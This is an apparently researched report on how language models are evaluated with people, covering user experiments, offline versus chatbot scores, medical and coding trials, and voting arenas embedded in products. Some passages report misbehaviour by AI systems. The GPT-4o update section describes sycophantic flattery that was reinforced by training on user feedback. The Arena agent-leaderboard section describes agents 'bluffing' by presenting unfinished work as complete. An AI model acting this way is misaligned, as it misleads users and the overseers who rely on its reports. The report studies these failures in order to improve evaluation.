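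Preferences varied widely within all five countries, so a separate ranking for each country would still average over large differences. But the survey compared answers chosen to express different values and did not rank models, so it cannot show whether Brazilians and Italians would put the same model first.

The survey also showed a limit on whose preferences any ranking can represent. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered the preferences of only 41% of participants. That percentage is approximate because GPT-4o classified the models' answers, and it had been right 80% to 91% of the time on answers of known type. If both answers in a battle are secular, someone who wants a religious one can only choose between them or call a tie. Even with a more representative panel, the votes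 would not record that preference.

Zhang and colleagues partly remedied this by asking one model to write four answers at once that represent different values, which raised the share of sets containing at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries. Such answers help an evaluator learn what people want, but ranking models still requires showing people the answers the models normally give.

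## Experiments with users: whether scores predict what people get from a model

Panel studies record which answers people like. An experiment with users can also measure whether people make better decisions or finish their work sooner, but it usually takes more effort to run. In *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, Liao and Xiao (2023) argue that evaluators should weigh this trade-off when choosing between methods. Liao works at Microsoft, which sells products built on language models.

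### Realism and cost

Liao and Xiao consider two kinds of realism: how closely a test matches the setting in which people will use the model, and how closely its measure matches what those people need. Their example is a tool that summarises earlier messages to help someone write the next one. Raters can judge whether a summary is fluent, but they can't tell whether it would help with the reply unless they know when and how the person will use it.

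The table applies their scheme to the company that drafts insurance letters, roughly in order of cost.

| Method | What the company would do | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Look up scores on a general writing test | Whether the models write good insurance letters |
| Preference judgements | Pay people to compare letters | Whether a policyholder would understand the letter |
| Preference judgements with context | Also tell raters about the policyholder's situation | How people read when their own money is at stake |
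| Simulated users | Have a model play the policyholder | Mistakes that people make and models don't |
| Controlled experiment | Give policyholders a letter and ask what they would do next | How they treat a letter that arrives on a busy day |
| Field study | Send the letters and count missed deadlines | Very little, but the mistakes reach real customers |

Liao and Xiao recommend using the realistic methods to check the cheaper ones. For example, if a field study showed that customers often missed deadlines, the company could ask raters how clear the deadline was and see whether their answers predicted missed deadlines. They accept cheap methods for early academic work, but think it is irresponsible for an organisation to release a model widely after using only those methods.

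### The same model inside and outside the product

Most benchmark scores come from offline evaluation, in which software sends questions to a model through its programming interface, with no information about the person asking. Consumer chatbots may use a person's earlier conversations, saved details or search history. *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared offline answers with those from a field evaluation, a test in the product that people use. Koyejo co-founded an AI company, Virtue AI, and has received research funding from OpenAI.

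The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through their APIs.

On all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or haircuts, the field answers varied more than the offline answers by each of three measures. When the prompt asked for companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of offline answers and 35% of field answers, and Patagonia in 91% and 37%. This result shows that offline tests describe the product inaccurately, but it doesn't show that the product is worse, because users may want more variety.

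The other four prompts were benchmark questions, two on medicine and two on ethics. On one medical question, the chatbots gave all four possible answers across users' accounts. But the researchers had chosen questions on which the models' offline answers already varied, so these results cannot show how often chatbot users get a wrong answer.

Because testing a whole benchmark in people's accounts would have cost too much, Wang, Ho and Koyejo simulated personalisation on 514 questions from the MMLU knowledge test. They added either a stranger's chat history or a short user profile to each prompt. Scores for ten simulated users covered a range comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. The researchers concluded that personalisation could completely reorder a ranking. This doesn't follow from the range alone, because differences between users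 tend to average out when an evaluator tests many users. The average ranking would change only if personalisation affected some models more than others.

They want evaluators to include simulated users in benchmark tests. They also ask companies to explain how personalisation works and to give researchers anonymised user profiles, or synthetic ones with a similar distribution.

Their field test could not isolate personalisation, because a chatbot also has hidden instructions and other software around the model. A Stanford team that again included Ho and Koyejo therefore turned personalisation off in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the programming interface and the chat website, with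 a fresh browser session for every question.

Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points lower on the chat websites, and all seven systems did worse there. The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, which presents a personal dispute and then a version with the blame reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more likely to side with the writer in both versions on the website, and its score was 28.4 points worse there.

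The systems also ranked differently on the website than through the programming interface. On a test of everyday reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Haiku through the programming interface (92.4% to 87.3%) but lower on the website (88.3% to 89.0%). Across the nine benchmarks, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on a test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%. Chance probably explains some of the reordering on MMLU, because the scores are so close.

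Adding publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' hidden instructions hardly changed the accuracy gap. Wang, Baumann and colleagues could not confirm that each website ran exactly the same model as the programming interface, so some of the gap may come from differences between models. Either way, an end user who chooses a chatbot by its offline score is relying on a test of something slightly different from the chatbot they will use.

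Offline scores are closer to what developers buy when they build products with a model, because offline tests and developers both use the model's programming interface. However, the developers' own instructions and software can still change the model's answers.

### When the public asks for medical advice

A field evaluation with fixed questions also leaves out how people decide what to ask in ordinary use. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain one or two of ten medical scenarios each. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

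Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

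The transcripts show that useful information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants had not told them enough. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. Second, participants often left the right condition out of their answers even when the model had suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and participants were not much better at picking out the relevant ones.

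Some of the fall from 94.9% may be due to the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it named any relevant condition, so a longer list was more likely to count, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The level-of-care question avoids this problem because it allowed only one answer. The drop there was smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

Two cheaper tests did not predict the results. The models' accuracy on 236 medical exam questions, which Bean and colleagues selected to cover the same conditions, was largely unrelated to how well people did on the matching scenarios. In some cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and how often they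 did so showed no relationship with how often real people did. With only ten scenarios per model, the study could have missed a moderate relationship, but exam scores and simulated patients both clearly overestimated how well people would do.

Results from other groups are more encouraging. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students may know which details to give a model and which suggestions to reject, but the two trials also used different cases, which could also explain the difference in results.

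Newer models have also helped untrained people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to several leading models beat a control group on seven of eight biology benchmarks, though the models often did better alone than with the novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared 77 novices who had models with 76 who had only the internet. For nearly every intermediate step, more of the novices with models reached it, but they were not consistently more likely to finish. Recording only completed tasks would have missed most of this benefit.

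Exam-style tests can also underestimate a model. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models on decisions about how urgently a patient needs care. The models averaged 70.1% on messages written as a patient might write them and 63.6% in an exam format. No patients took part, so the study did not measure how well people would do with the models.

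### When people answer questions or write code

The medical trial's exam questions covered the same conditions as its scenarios, but not the same cases. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) at Microsoft made a closer comparison by turning 396 questions from the MMLU benchmark, on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, into conversations. In the main study, 650 people answered some questions alone and others with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. They could ask the model whatever they liked, and received $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer.

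Tested without users, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, the gap shrank to nine points if they went straight to the model and five if they first tried the question themselves. The benchmark ranking was therefore correct, but the benchmark gap greatly overstated the difference for users. A company might reasonably accept a five-point loss for a model small enough to run on its customers' phones.

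Experiments with users also become more expensive, because detecting a five-point gap takes about 25 times as many answers as detecting a 25-point one.

Only 34% of conversations resembled the benchmark, with the person copying the question almost exactly and submitting the model's answer. People often asked a related question or left out a number the model needed. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, so in most of them the person never had a right answer to accept or reject.

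Users also corrected some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's, which helps explain why the gap shrank. When people tried a question first and then used a model, 54% of their wrong answers became right and 10% of their right answers became wrong.

*The RealHumanEval*, by Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), measured how quickly programmers worked. The 243 participants, mostly students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as possible. Each worked either without a model or with one of seven models, which offered suggestions in the code editor or answered questions in a chat window. Some of the researchers worked at IBM or at a laboratory it runs with MIT.

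Programmers generally worked faster with models that had higher benchmark scores, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. The chat version of CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher than the 7B version on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and its users were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8% faster. These estimates are rough because only 25 to 35 programmers used each model. The 95% confidence interval for the 8% runs from 11% slower to 25% faster, so the experiment does not rule out a substantial benefit.

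The number of completed tasks did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that 35 minutes was too short for time savings to add up to another finished task.

### Whether people prefer what helps them

Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether programmers favoured the models that saved them time. The table compares three models with a control group that averaged 400 seconds per task. The times and ratings combine the editor and chat versions.

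| Model | Change in time per task | Editor suggestions accepted | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |

CodeLlama 34B saved programmers much more time than the 7B model, but they accepted fewer of its suggestions and rated it less helpful. They complained that its suggestions in the editor ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds instead of five.

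Mozannar and colleagues concluded that preferences do not correlate with performance, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The conclusion depends mainly on one model, and the difference between 9% and 5% was not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 came first on all three measures in the table. Each programmer also used only one assistant, so the ratings are not preference judgements between two models. How often programmers kept the suggestions they had accepted was a better guide to time savings than how often they accepted them. Accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B stayed in the code more often than those from the 7B model, which matches the time savings.

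An older paper, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), found a clearer conflict between users' ratings and their results. It tested four models from before ChatGPT on five kinds of task. People solving crosswords rated TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, as significantly more helpful than the others. But it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles, and on another they did worse with it. The researchers suspected that its wrong answers were so fluent and confident that people mistook them for help.

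On multiple-choice questions, however, people did best with the model they rated most helpful, TextDavinci. They answered 69% correctly with it, compared with 48% to 54% with the other three models. One possible explanation is that its lead was wide enough for people to notice.

Open conversation may have no benefit to measure apart from the user's experience of it. If someone is talking for enjoyment, wanting to continue is good evidence that they are enjoying it. Lee and colleagues found that people were as willing to continue talking to an older GPT-3 model as to TextDavinci, although TextDavinci scored higher on fluency, good sense and most other qualities. The older model's replies were more specific to what people had said.

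The benefits of using a model can also change over time. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) cites research in which AI help improved people's immediate results but reduced their motivation and learning. A student may prefer the assistant that supplies the full solution, get a better mark on the homework and then do worse in the exam. Neither a preference vote nor a measure of homework accuracy would detect the worse exam result.

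People's confidence is not a reliable substitute for measuring the outcome either. In the *Novice Uplift* study, people with models were more confident on every task, including the tasks that the models did better on their own.

For the insurance company, the simplest solution is to measure both preference and understanding. Suppose 60% of policyholders prefer model A's letters, but 70% of those who read a letter from A can then state the payment deadline, compared with 80% of those who read one from B. Detecting the preference takes 263 decisive judgements. Detecting the difference in understanding with the same statistical power takes about 780 readers, 390 per model. At five minutes each and $15 an hour, those readers would cost about $980, compared with $330 for the preference judgements. If policyholders could lose their cover by missing a deadline, the extra $650 is well worth spending.

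### The cost of experiments and how soon they date

A common objection to experiments with users is that they are too slow and expensive. Payments to participants were modest in the three main experiments:

| Experiment | People | Approximate pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 | £2,900 |
| Chang and colleagues, main study | 650 | $3,300 to $4,100 |
| Mozannar and colleagues | 243 | $3,600 |

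The two American totals are close to the insurance company's $3,700 budget for comparing one pair of models and far below the $94,000 or more per model for GDPval's expert grading. The full cost of an experiment is higher because researchers must also build the software, run pilots and pay recruitment fees. Bean and colleagues needed seven doctors to prepare and check their scenarios and had to replace 98 participants when the models failed to respond.

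Much of this preparation can be reused. Each group in the medical trial cost about £730 in participants' pay, so testing one more model on the same scenarios would be fairly cheap. A new trial should also repeat the control group, since search engines change and the old results may no longer show how well people do without a chatbot.

Publication takes longer than the experiment. Bean and colleagues collected their data in less than two months and finished in October 2024, but the paper appeared in February 2026, when much newer models were available. A company running the same kind of test for its own use could have acted on the results within weeks.

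Simulated users are faster still, but they work only if they make the same mistakes as people. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real conversations from their study, then had it play the user on new questions. Training raised the correlation between its accuracy and real people's from about 0.4 to 0.63 with GPT-4o as the assistant and 0.65 with Llama. For Llama, however, testing the model alone already gave a correlation of 0.61, so the simulation added little.

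A simulation may work better when the user has fewer decisions to make. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested assistants on 36 tasks in which a simulated user followed the assistant's instructions. Switching the model that played the user changed an assistant's result by at most three tasks, and three human participants produced similar success rates. Three people are too few to represent the public, and the participants did not have to work out which symptoms to mention. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) proposes using interactive benchmarks before expensive human studies, which is sensible if the simulation is used to reject poor models and people still test the rest.

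The exact accuracy figures from 2024 are out of date. So is any general conclusion that models do not help the public, since newer biology experiments found clear benefits. People may still have the problems seen in the conversations, where they did not know which facts to give the model and struggled to choose between its suggestions. *Novice Uplift* also found, with newer models, that people often did worse than the models alone.

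Developers could reduce the first problem by training models to ask better questions. In *MedRoundsQA*, trainee doctors and models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The doctors diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly and the models 27%, and the doctors used 40% fewer turns. A benchmark that supplies all the symptoms at the start cannot measure whether models are getting better at asking for them.

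## Trials inside working applications: collecting preferences where models are used

Researchers who run user experiments have to recruit people and invent tasks for them. A product's owner can avoid both by occasionally showing existing users two models' answers to a real request and asking them to pick one.

The insurance-letter company could do this with its own clerks. For one letter in 20, the software would show the clerk two unlabelled drafts, and the clerk would send the better one. A company that drafts a million letters a year would collect the 927 judgements it needs to detect a margin of 0.06 in about a week. If a second draft takes two minutes to read, the comparisons would add about 31 hours to the clerks' work, compared with 77 hours for hired raters. The policyholders would see only the chosen draft, so the trial would not collect their preferences.

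### How Inclusion Arena works

*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) ranks language models using votes from users of two apps. Joyland offers conversations with invented characters, and T-Box offers AI agents for practical tasks. The system interrupts some conversations at random. It sends the user's latest message, the conversation so far and the app's instructions to two or three models, then asks the user to choose the best of the unlabelled answers. A choice among three answers counts as two pairwise wins. The scores come from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the pairwise wins.

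A new model starts with placement matches, in which the system compares it repeatedly with the model in the middle of the ranking. If the new model wins most of these matches, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. With 49 models, five or six rounds are enough to find its approximate place.

In a simulation, Wang and colleagues used ten battles per placement. With so few battles, mistakes would be common, whether the battles were split between several rounds or even all used on one opponent. A new model with a 60% chance of winning each battle would still lose most of the ten about 17% of the time. Later battles can correct the mistake, because a model placed too low will keep beating its neighbours.

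After placement, the system mostly pairs models whose scores differ by less than a set threshold. The information from a battle is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first model wins. This is 0.25 for equal models and 0.083 for models 400 points apart, so a battle between equals gives about three times as much information. But if the threshold is too narrow, models at the top and bottom of the ranking are compared only through a long chain of models between them, and errors build up along the chain.

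With 100 invented models, a threshold of about 150 points gave the most accurate scores. The method helped less when Wang and colleagues tried it on real Chatbot Arena votes, where it matched Arena's own sampling only once the threshold reached about 250 points. At one such setting, it needed 66% of the votes to reach the accuracy that Arena's sampling reached with 75%, or about one-eighth fewer votes. It would help even less with today's leading models, whose scores are so close that a 250-point threshold would allow every pairing among them.

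### Half a million votes, nearly all from one app

By July 2025, Inclusion Arena had 46,611 active users and, after filtering, 501,003 comparisons. One app supplied 493,094 of these (98.4%). Wang and colleagues don't name the app, but it is almost certainly Joyland. Its conversations averaged nine turns, compared with two in the other app, and the researchers note that practical tools tend to have shorter conversations. The App Store's *Joyland AI* page advertises anime companions, virtual dating and text-based adventures.

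The ranking therefore mostly measures which models people enjoy talking to as fictional characters. These preferences come from real users, but a company that writes insurance letters has little reason to think its customers would rank the models the same way. Wang and colleagues accept that a model may win in one app and lose in another, and plan a separate ranking for each app.

The filtering also removes part of what users experience, because the researchers discard comparisons in which a model refused to answer or its reply failed to arrive properly. A model that refuses one request in five could still rank first based on its answers to the other four, although someone using the app would soon notice the refusals.

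Wang and colleagues also argue that their ranking is reliable partly because its results are more consistent than Chatbot Arena's, meaning that if model A beats B and B beats C, A usually beats C. This consistency makes a single score per model more appropriate. But votes on one kind of conversation should be more consistent than votes on everything from poems to programming, so the finding may reflect a narrow range of tasks rather than better data.

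Second, they argue that the ranking is harder to manipulate. Users normally have to register and can't choose when a comparison appears, so a dishonest voter would have to spend much longer on each vote than on a public voting site. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it with a simulated attack. Some of their figures also conflict. They report 501,003 comparisons in one place and "over 40,000" during three months of growth in another, and they sometimes give the number of models as 42 and sometimes as 49.

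The platform's makers also develop models. Its main research team works at inclusionAI, which describes itself on its own page as the home of open-source AI projects from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The OpenInfra Foundation's *Meet Ant Group* lists Ant Group's Ling, Ring and Ming models. This doesn't show that the ranking favours anyone, but outsiders would need the votes to check, and Wang and colleagues have promised to publish only some of them.

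### Comparisons in a code editor and a chat app

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added comparisons to a popular code editor. The team included the chief executive and a co-founder of Arena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes comparisons inside the company's own chat app. Scale AI sells training data to developers whose models it ranks.

| | Inclusion Arena | Copilot Arena | SEAL Showdown |
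|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 46,611, nearly all in one app | 1,642 programmers | Verified account holders with a median age of 31 |
| What counts as a preference | Choosing the best of two or three answers | Accepting one of two code completions | Choosing left, right, "both good" or "both bad" |
| Order of answers | Not reported | Random | Adjusted for in the formula |
| Delay | No correction reported | Shows both only when both are ready | Shows both as they arrive, then adjusts the scores |
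| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Not reported | 0.62 for coding, 0.48 overall | Not reported |

Copilot Arena shows two completions, one above the other, where the programmer is typing. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and either counts as a vote. Over three months, the system showed more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected 11,604 votes, or about one for every 390 suggestions. The ranking excludes cases where programmers ignored both completions, so it can't show whether either model was good enough to use.

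Programmers chose the top completion 86% of the time. They took a median of six seconds, which suggests that they weren't just pressing Tab automatically. Chi and colleagues randomised the order, so the bias did not favour any model, but it made differences between models harder to detect. Suppose programmers would choose model A 60% of the time if position made no difference. If the top completion wins 86% of votes between equal models, A wins about 90% of the time when shown on top and 20% when shown below. Its overall share falls to 55%, and detecting its lead takes about four times as many votes.

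A position term in the Bradley-Terry fit would reduce that to about twice as many, but Copilot Arena's formula has none. The omission may partly explain why its scores are so close together that the first of the ten models should beat the last in only about 55% of votes.

Copilot Arena's ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's, and between −0.15 and 0.10 with those of three automatic coding benchmarks. Chi and colleagues conclude that human feedback reflects something the benchmarks do not measure. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because with at most ten models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.62 runs from about 0 to 0.9.

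The researchers also found that the type of work mattered more than the programming language. Win rates differed by more than 16.6 percentage points between building websites or servers and solving algorithm problems for 14 of the 45 pairs of models, but only three pairs showed a difference that large between Python and other languages. Only about 18% of the data concerned algorithms, which would mean roughly 46 votes per pair if the same share applied to votes, so chance could explain some of the 14 changes.

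The product's software affects the ranking too. A completion often has to fit between existing lines of code, whereas most chat models are trained to write forwards from a prompt. Chi and colleagues asked the models to repeat some of the surrounding code, then removed the repeated part automatically. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on one test from 56% to 73%. The same models might rank differently in a code editor that uses a different workaround.

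SEAL Showdown interrupts people who are already talking to a model they have chosen. They can skip the comparison before seeing any answers. Otherwise, the app shows one answer from their current model and one from another model, with the names hidden. The conversation continues with the answer they prefer, and the app suggests switching to the model that wrote it. Because people may favour the model that wrote the earlier replies, Scale AI adds a term for this to its formula.

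About 60% of Scale's users took part in three or fewer comparisons, and coding made up only 12.4% of prompts. However, these people may not be typical chatbot users. Scale had their résumés, which an ordinary chat app would not have, and worked out from them that 89% had at least some college education.

The two projects found different effects of delay. In Copilot Arena, programmers were less likely to accept either completion if they had to wait. In SEAL Showdown, people tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that users may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, but admits there could be another explanation. After Scale adjusted for loading time, length and formatting, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. The adjusted ranking compares models as if they were equally fast, so a company whose customers dislike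 waiting should also look at response times.

### Scoring whole sessions instead of answers

Comparing two answers becomes impractical when a model spends an hour building a website. In June 2026, Arena introduced a leaderboard for agents that does not ask people to compare anything. It assigns each session to a randomly chosen model, and the user works with that model alone. According to Arena's rules of 18 November, the score is the equally weighted average of four signals:

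- Task completion: how often users confirm that the task is done.
- Praise versus complaint: whether users' messages contain more explicit praise than complaint.
- Steerability: how often the model's next response resolves a user's correction.
- Bash reliability: how quickly the model recovers after its own mistake makes a computer command fail.

For each signal, Arena compares each model's average result with the average across all models. Random assignment makes this comparison much fairer than one based on ordinary usage data, where people with harder tasks may choose stronger models. On 13 August, Arena (2026) had data from 1,793,983 sessions. Claude Opus 5 led with a score 12.19% above average, at $1.78 per task, while a version of GPT-5.5 scored 7.73% above average at $0.74. These costs come from real sessions, so they include the extra steps a model takes and the extra requests users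 make before they are satisfied.

Even with random assignment, some signals can favor the model that leaves more tasks wrong. Suppose model A makes mistakes in 10 of 100 tasks and fixes 5 of them after a correction, while model B makes mistakes in 40 and fixes 28. B scores 70% for steerability and A scores 50%, but B leaves 12 tasks wrong and A leaves 5. Bash reliability has the same weakness because it measures how well a model recovers from mistakes, not how many it makes.

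Users may also press the approval button without noticing that the agent hasn't finished the task. Arena found that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented it as complete, which it calls "bluffing". It has measured this separately since 8 October, when it introduced an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, according to its *Product Changelog*.

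### Signals that need no vote

Product owners can also infer preferences from what people already do, which is cheap and doesn't interrupt anyone. Suppose clerks send 80% of model A's letters without editing them and 78% of model B's. Detecting that difference with 90% power takes about 8,700 letters per model. A company drafting a million letters a year would produce enough in under a week, but one drafting 10,000 a year would need about 21 months.

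Users' behaviour can be hard to interpret. A programmer may accept a code suggestion because it appeared first, or because it is quicker to correct than to write from scratch. Checking whether the code is still there later is more informative, and it was a better guide to time saved than acceptance in the 2024 experiment with programmers described earlier. But code can also survive because nobody has found the bug in it. Likewise, a clerk may send a letter unedited without noticing that it states the wrong sum.

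Rephrasing a request usually suggests that the first answer was unsatisfactory, but a good answer can also help someone ask a better question. Silence is harder to interpret, because people stop asking when they have what they need, when they give up, and when they believe a wrong answer. Some people in the British medical trial left out necessary information and never mentioned more symptoms. A system that counted silence as satisfaction could have recorded those conversations as successes.

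People may return to a product the next day because it is useful, but also out of habit, because their employer pays for it, or because yesterday's answer didn't work. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company may return daily whether or not it does them any good. For some products, fewer visits are better, since a policyholder who understands an insurer's letter has no reason to contact the insurer again.

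### The GPT-4o update that users seemed to like

An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows how badly such signals can mislead. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how training on user feedback contributed to a model's sycophancy. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

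The second was the decision to release. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Offline evaluations also looked good, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of users' positive signals, and later called this "the wrong call".

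This is a serious objection to in-application evaluation, because the A/B test involved real users making their own requests in the product itself, which is everything supporters of the method ask for. People may like an answer that agrees with them and only later discover that it was bad advice. OpenAI also lists side-by-side preferences among the measures it uses in A/B tests, so asking people to compare two answers may not expose the problem. The risk is probably greatest for personal advice and companionship, where agreement can be most welcome and nobody checks the result.

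The case does not show how often this happens. OpenAI did not publish the test results, and it describes the influence of user feedback only as likely. The same update also changed several other things, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Offline tests missed the fault, but two days of monitoring the product in use, including user feedback, convinced the company that something was wrong.

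A better response is to keep testing in the product but stop treating immediate approval as proof of benefit. OpenAI promised to test specifically for sycophancy and to let testers' concerns block a release even if the A/B results look good. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice has consequences people notice, but it may not help someone who stays happy for months with an assistant that always agrees, so evaluators also need to measure outcomes, such as missed deadlines.

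### Privacy, consent and unpublished votes

These trials are also intrusive because they are realistic. To compare two models, the product may have to send the same private text to two developers instead of one. In the insurance example, the clerk could agree to this, but the text would concern a policyholder who might not know about the trial. Before starting, the company would need to confirm that it has the legal right to share the policyholder's details, or remove them from the prompts.

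Consent requirements also affect who takes part. Copilot Arena has to send the programmer's current file to its servers and to the model providers. It keeps the code for research by default, but users can opt out, and Chi and colleagues advise people working on sensitive code to do so. Inclusion Arena keeps only data that users have explicitly authorised. Both policies are reasonable, but the data may include too little of the confidential work that many companies care about.

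The French government's voting site, compar:IA, publishes nearly everything it collects. It is a separate website, not a trial inside a product, and anyone can use it without an account after agreeing to the reuse of their data. By 7 February 2026 it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. Software withholds any conversation that seems to contain personal information, about 5% of the total. According to *compar:IA*, people are often reluctant to enter work-related or confidential requests because their prompts may become public. They may also type short prompts to test the models instead of doing real tasks. The site's page *From votes to a leaderboard* warns that the ranking reflects users' preferences and not factual accuracy.

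Commercial product owners usually publish much less. Scale AI doesn't give outsiders the votes behind its ranking, and waits at least 60 days before supplying data from similar conversations. It has a sound reason, since developers could otherwise train their models on the kind of prompts used to rank them, as the audit of Chatbot Arena showed. But the secrecy also prevents anyone else from recalculating the scores or checking whether Scale's adjustments are sensible.

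Publishing the judgements without the conversations would be a useful compromise. Each record could contain the two models, their positions, the delay, the length of each answer, the type of task and the user's choice. Copilot Arena already logs most of these details separately from the code. Outsiders could use these records to recalculate the ranking and look for order effects, but they couldn't judge whether the answers were correct. The product owner would still have to remove rare combinations of details that might identify someone.

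Another option is a private trial with professionals who have agreed to take part. *compar:IA* proposes specialised sites of this kind, with explicit consent and tighter limits on access to the data. A group of insurers could share the cost and let an independent researcher inspect the letters under a confidentiality agreement. Insurers that run separate trials and keep the results private may still choose the right model, but each will pay to collect much the same evidence.

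## Prototype rankings weighted by the person choosing a model

A trial inside a working product gives very relevant judgements, but many builder-consumers have too few users to run one. They could instead reuse votes from public sites, counting only those on prompts like their own. Several research groups have built prototypes that let the person choosing a model decide which judgements count, and by how much. The idea addresses a frequent complaint from builders in interviews that published scores are based on other people's tasks.

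### What Arena's visitors ask

In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), Jung, Lee and colleagues at Yonsei University analysed 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. A language model described each prompt in a few words, and software sorted the descriptions into 400 clusters. Another model grouped the clusters into 53 categories under eight broad headings. The researchers checked this grouping by hand and moved 13% of the clusters.

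About 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI. More than 1,000 were only greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles, although the two answers often hardly differed. In 205 prompts, visitors asked how many r's are in "strawberry". In the overall ranking, a vote on any of these prompts counts as much as a vote on a business letter.

The order of the models changed with the type of prompt. The rankings for home maintenance and applied engineering each correlated above 0.93 with the overall ranking, but the ranking for data processing correlated at only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, from a Chinese developer, ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics.

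Chance explains some of these changes. An average category contains about 70 decisive battles per model, few enough for chance to move a score by about 40 points. The lowest of the 53 correlations is probably low partly by chance. The researchers also ranked models by win rate, so a model that happened to meet weak opponents in a category would look better than it was. But chance can't explain the MiniMax result, because the model won 138 mathematics battles and lost 30, which is more than eight standard errors from its results on other prompts.

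### Questions that a vote cannot settle

Choosing the right prompts doesn't help if the votes on them measure the wrong thing. Jung and colleagues found 2,773 mathematics prompts with a definite answer and had two model judges mark the answers. In 23% of the 2,143 battles where the judges agreed about both answers, one answer was right and the other wrong. Voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. Their mistakes included problems about discounts and taxes, which are similar to the sums in an insurance letter.

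Both answers were correct in another 67% of the battles, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those. The answers usually differed in style, such as how concise or detailed they were. A builder who weights mathematics heavily will therefore get a ranking based partly on style.

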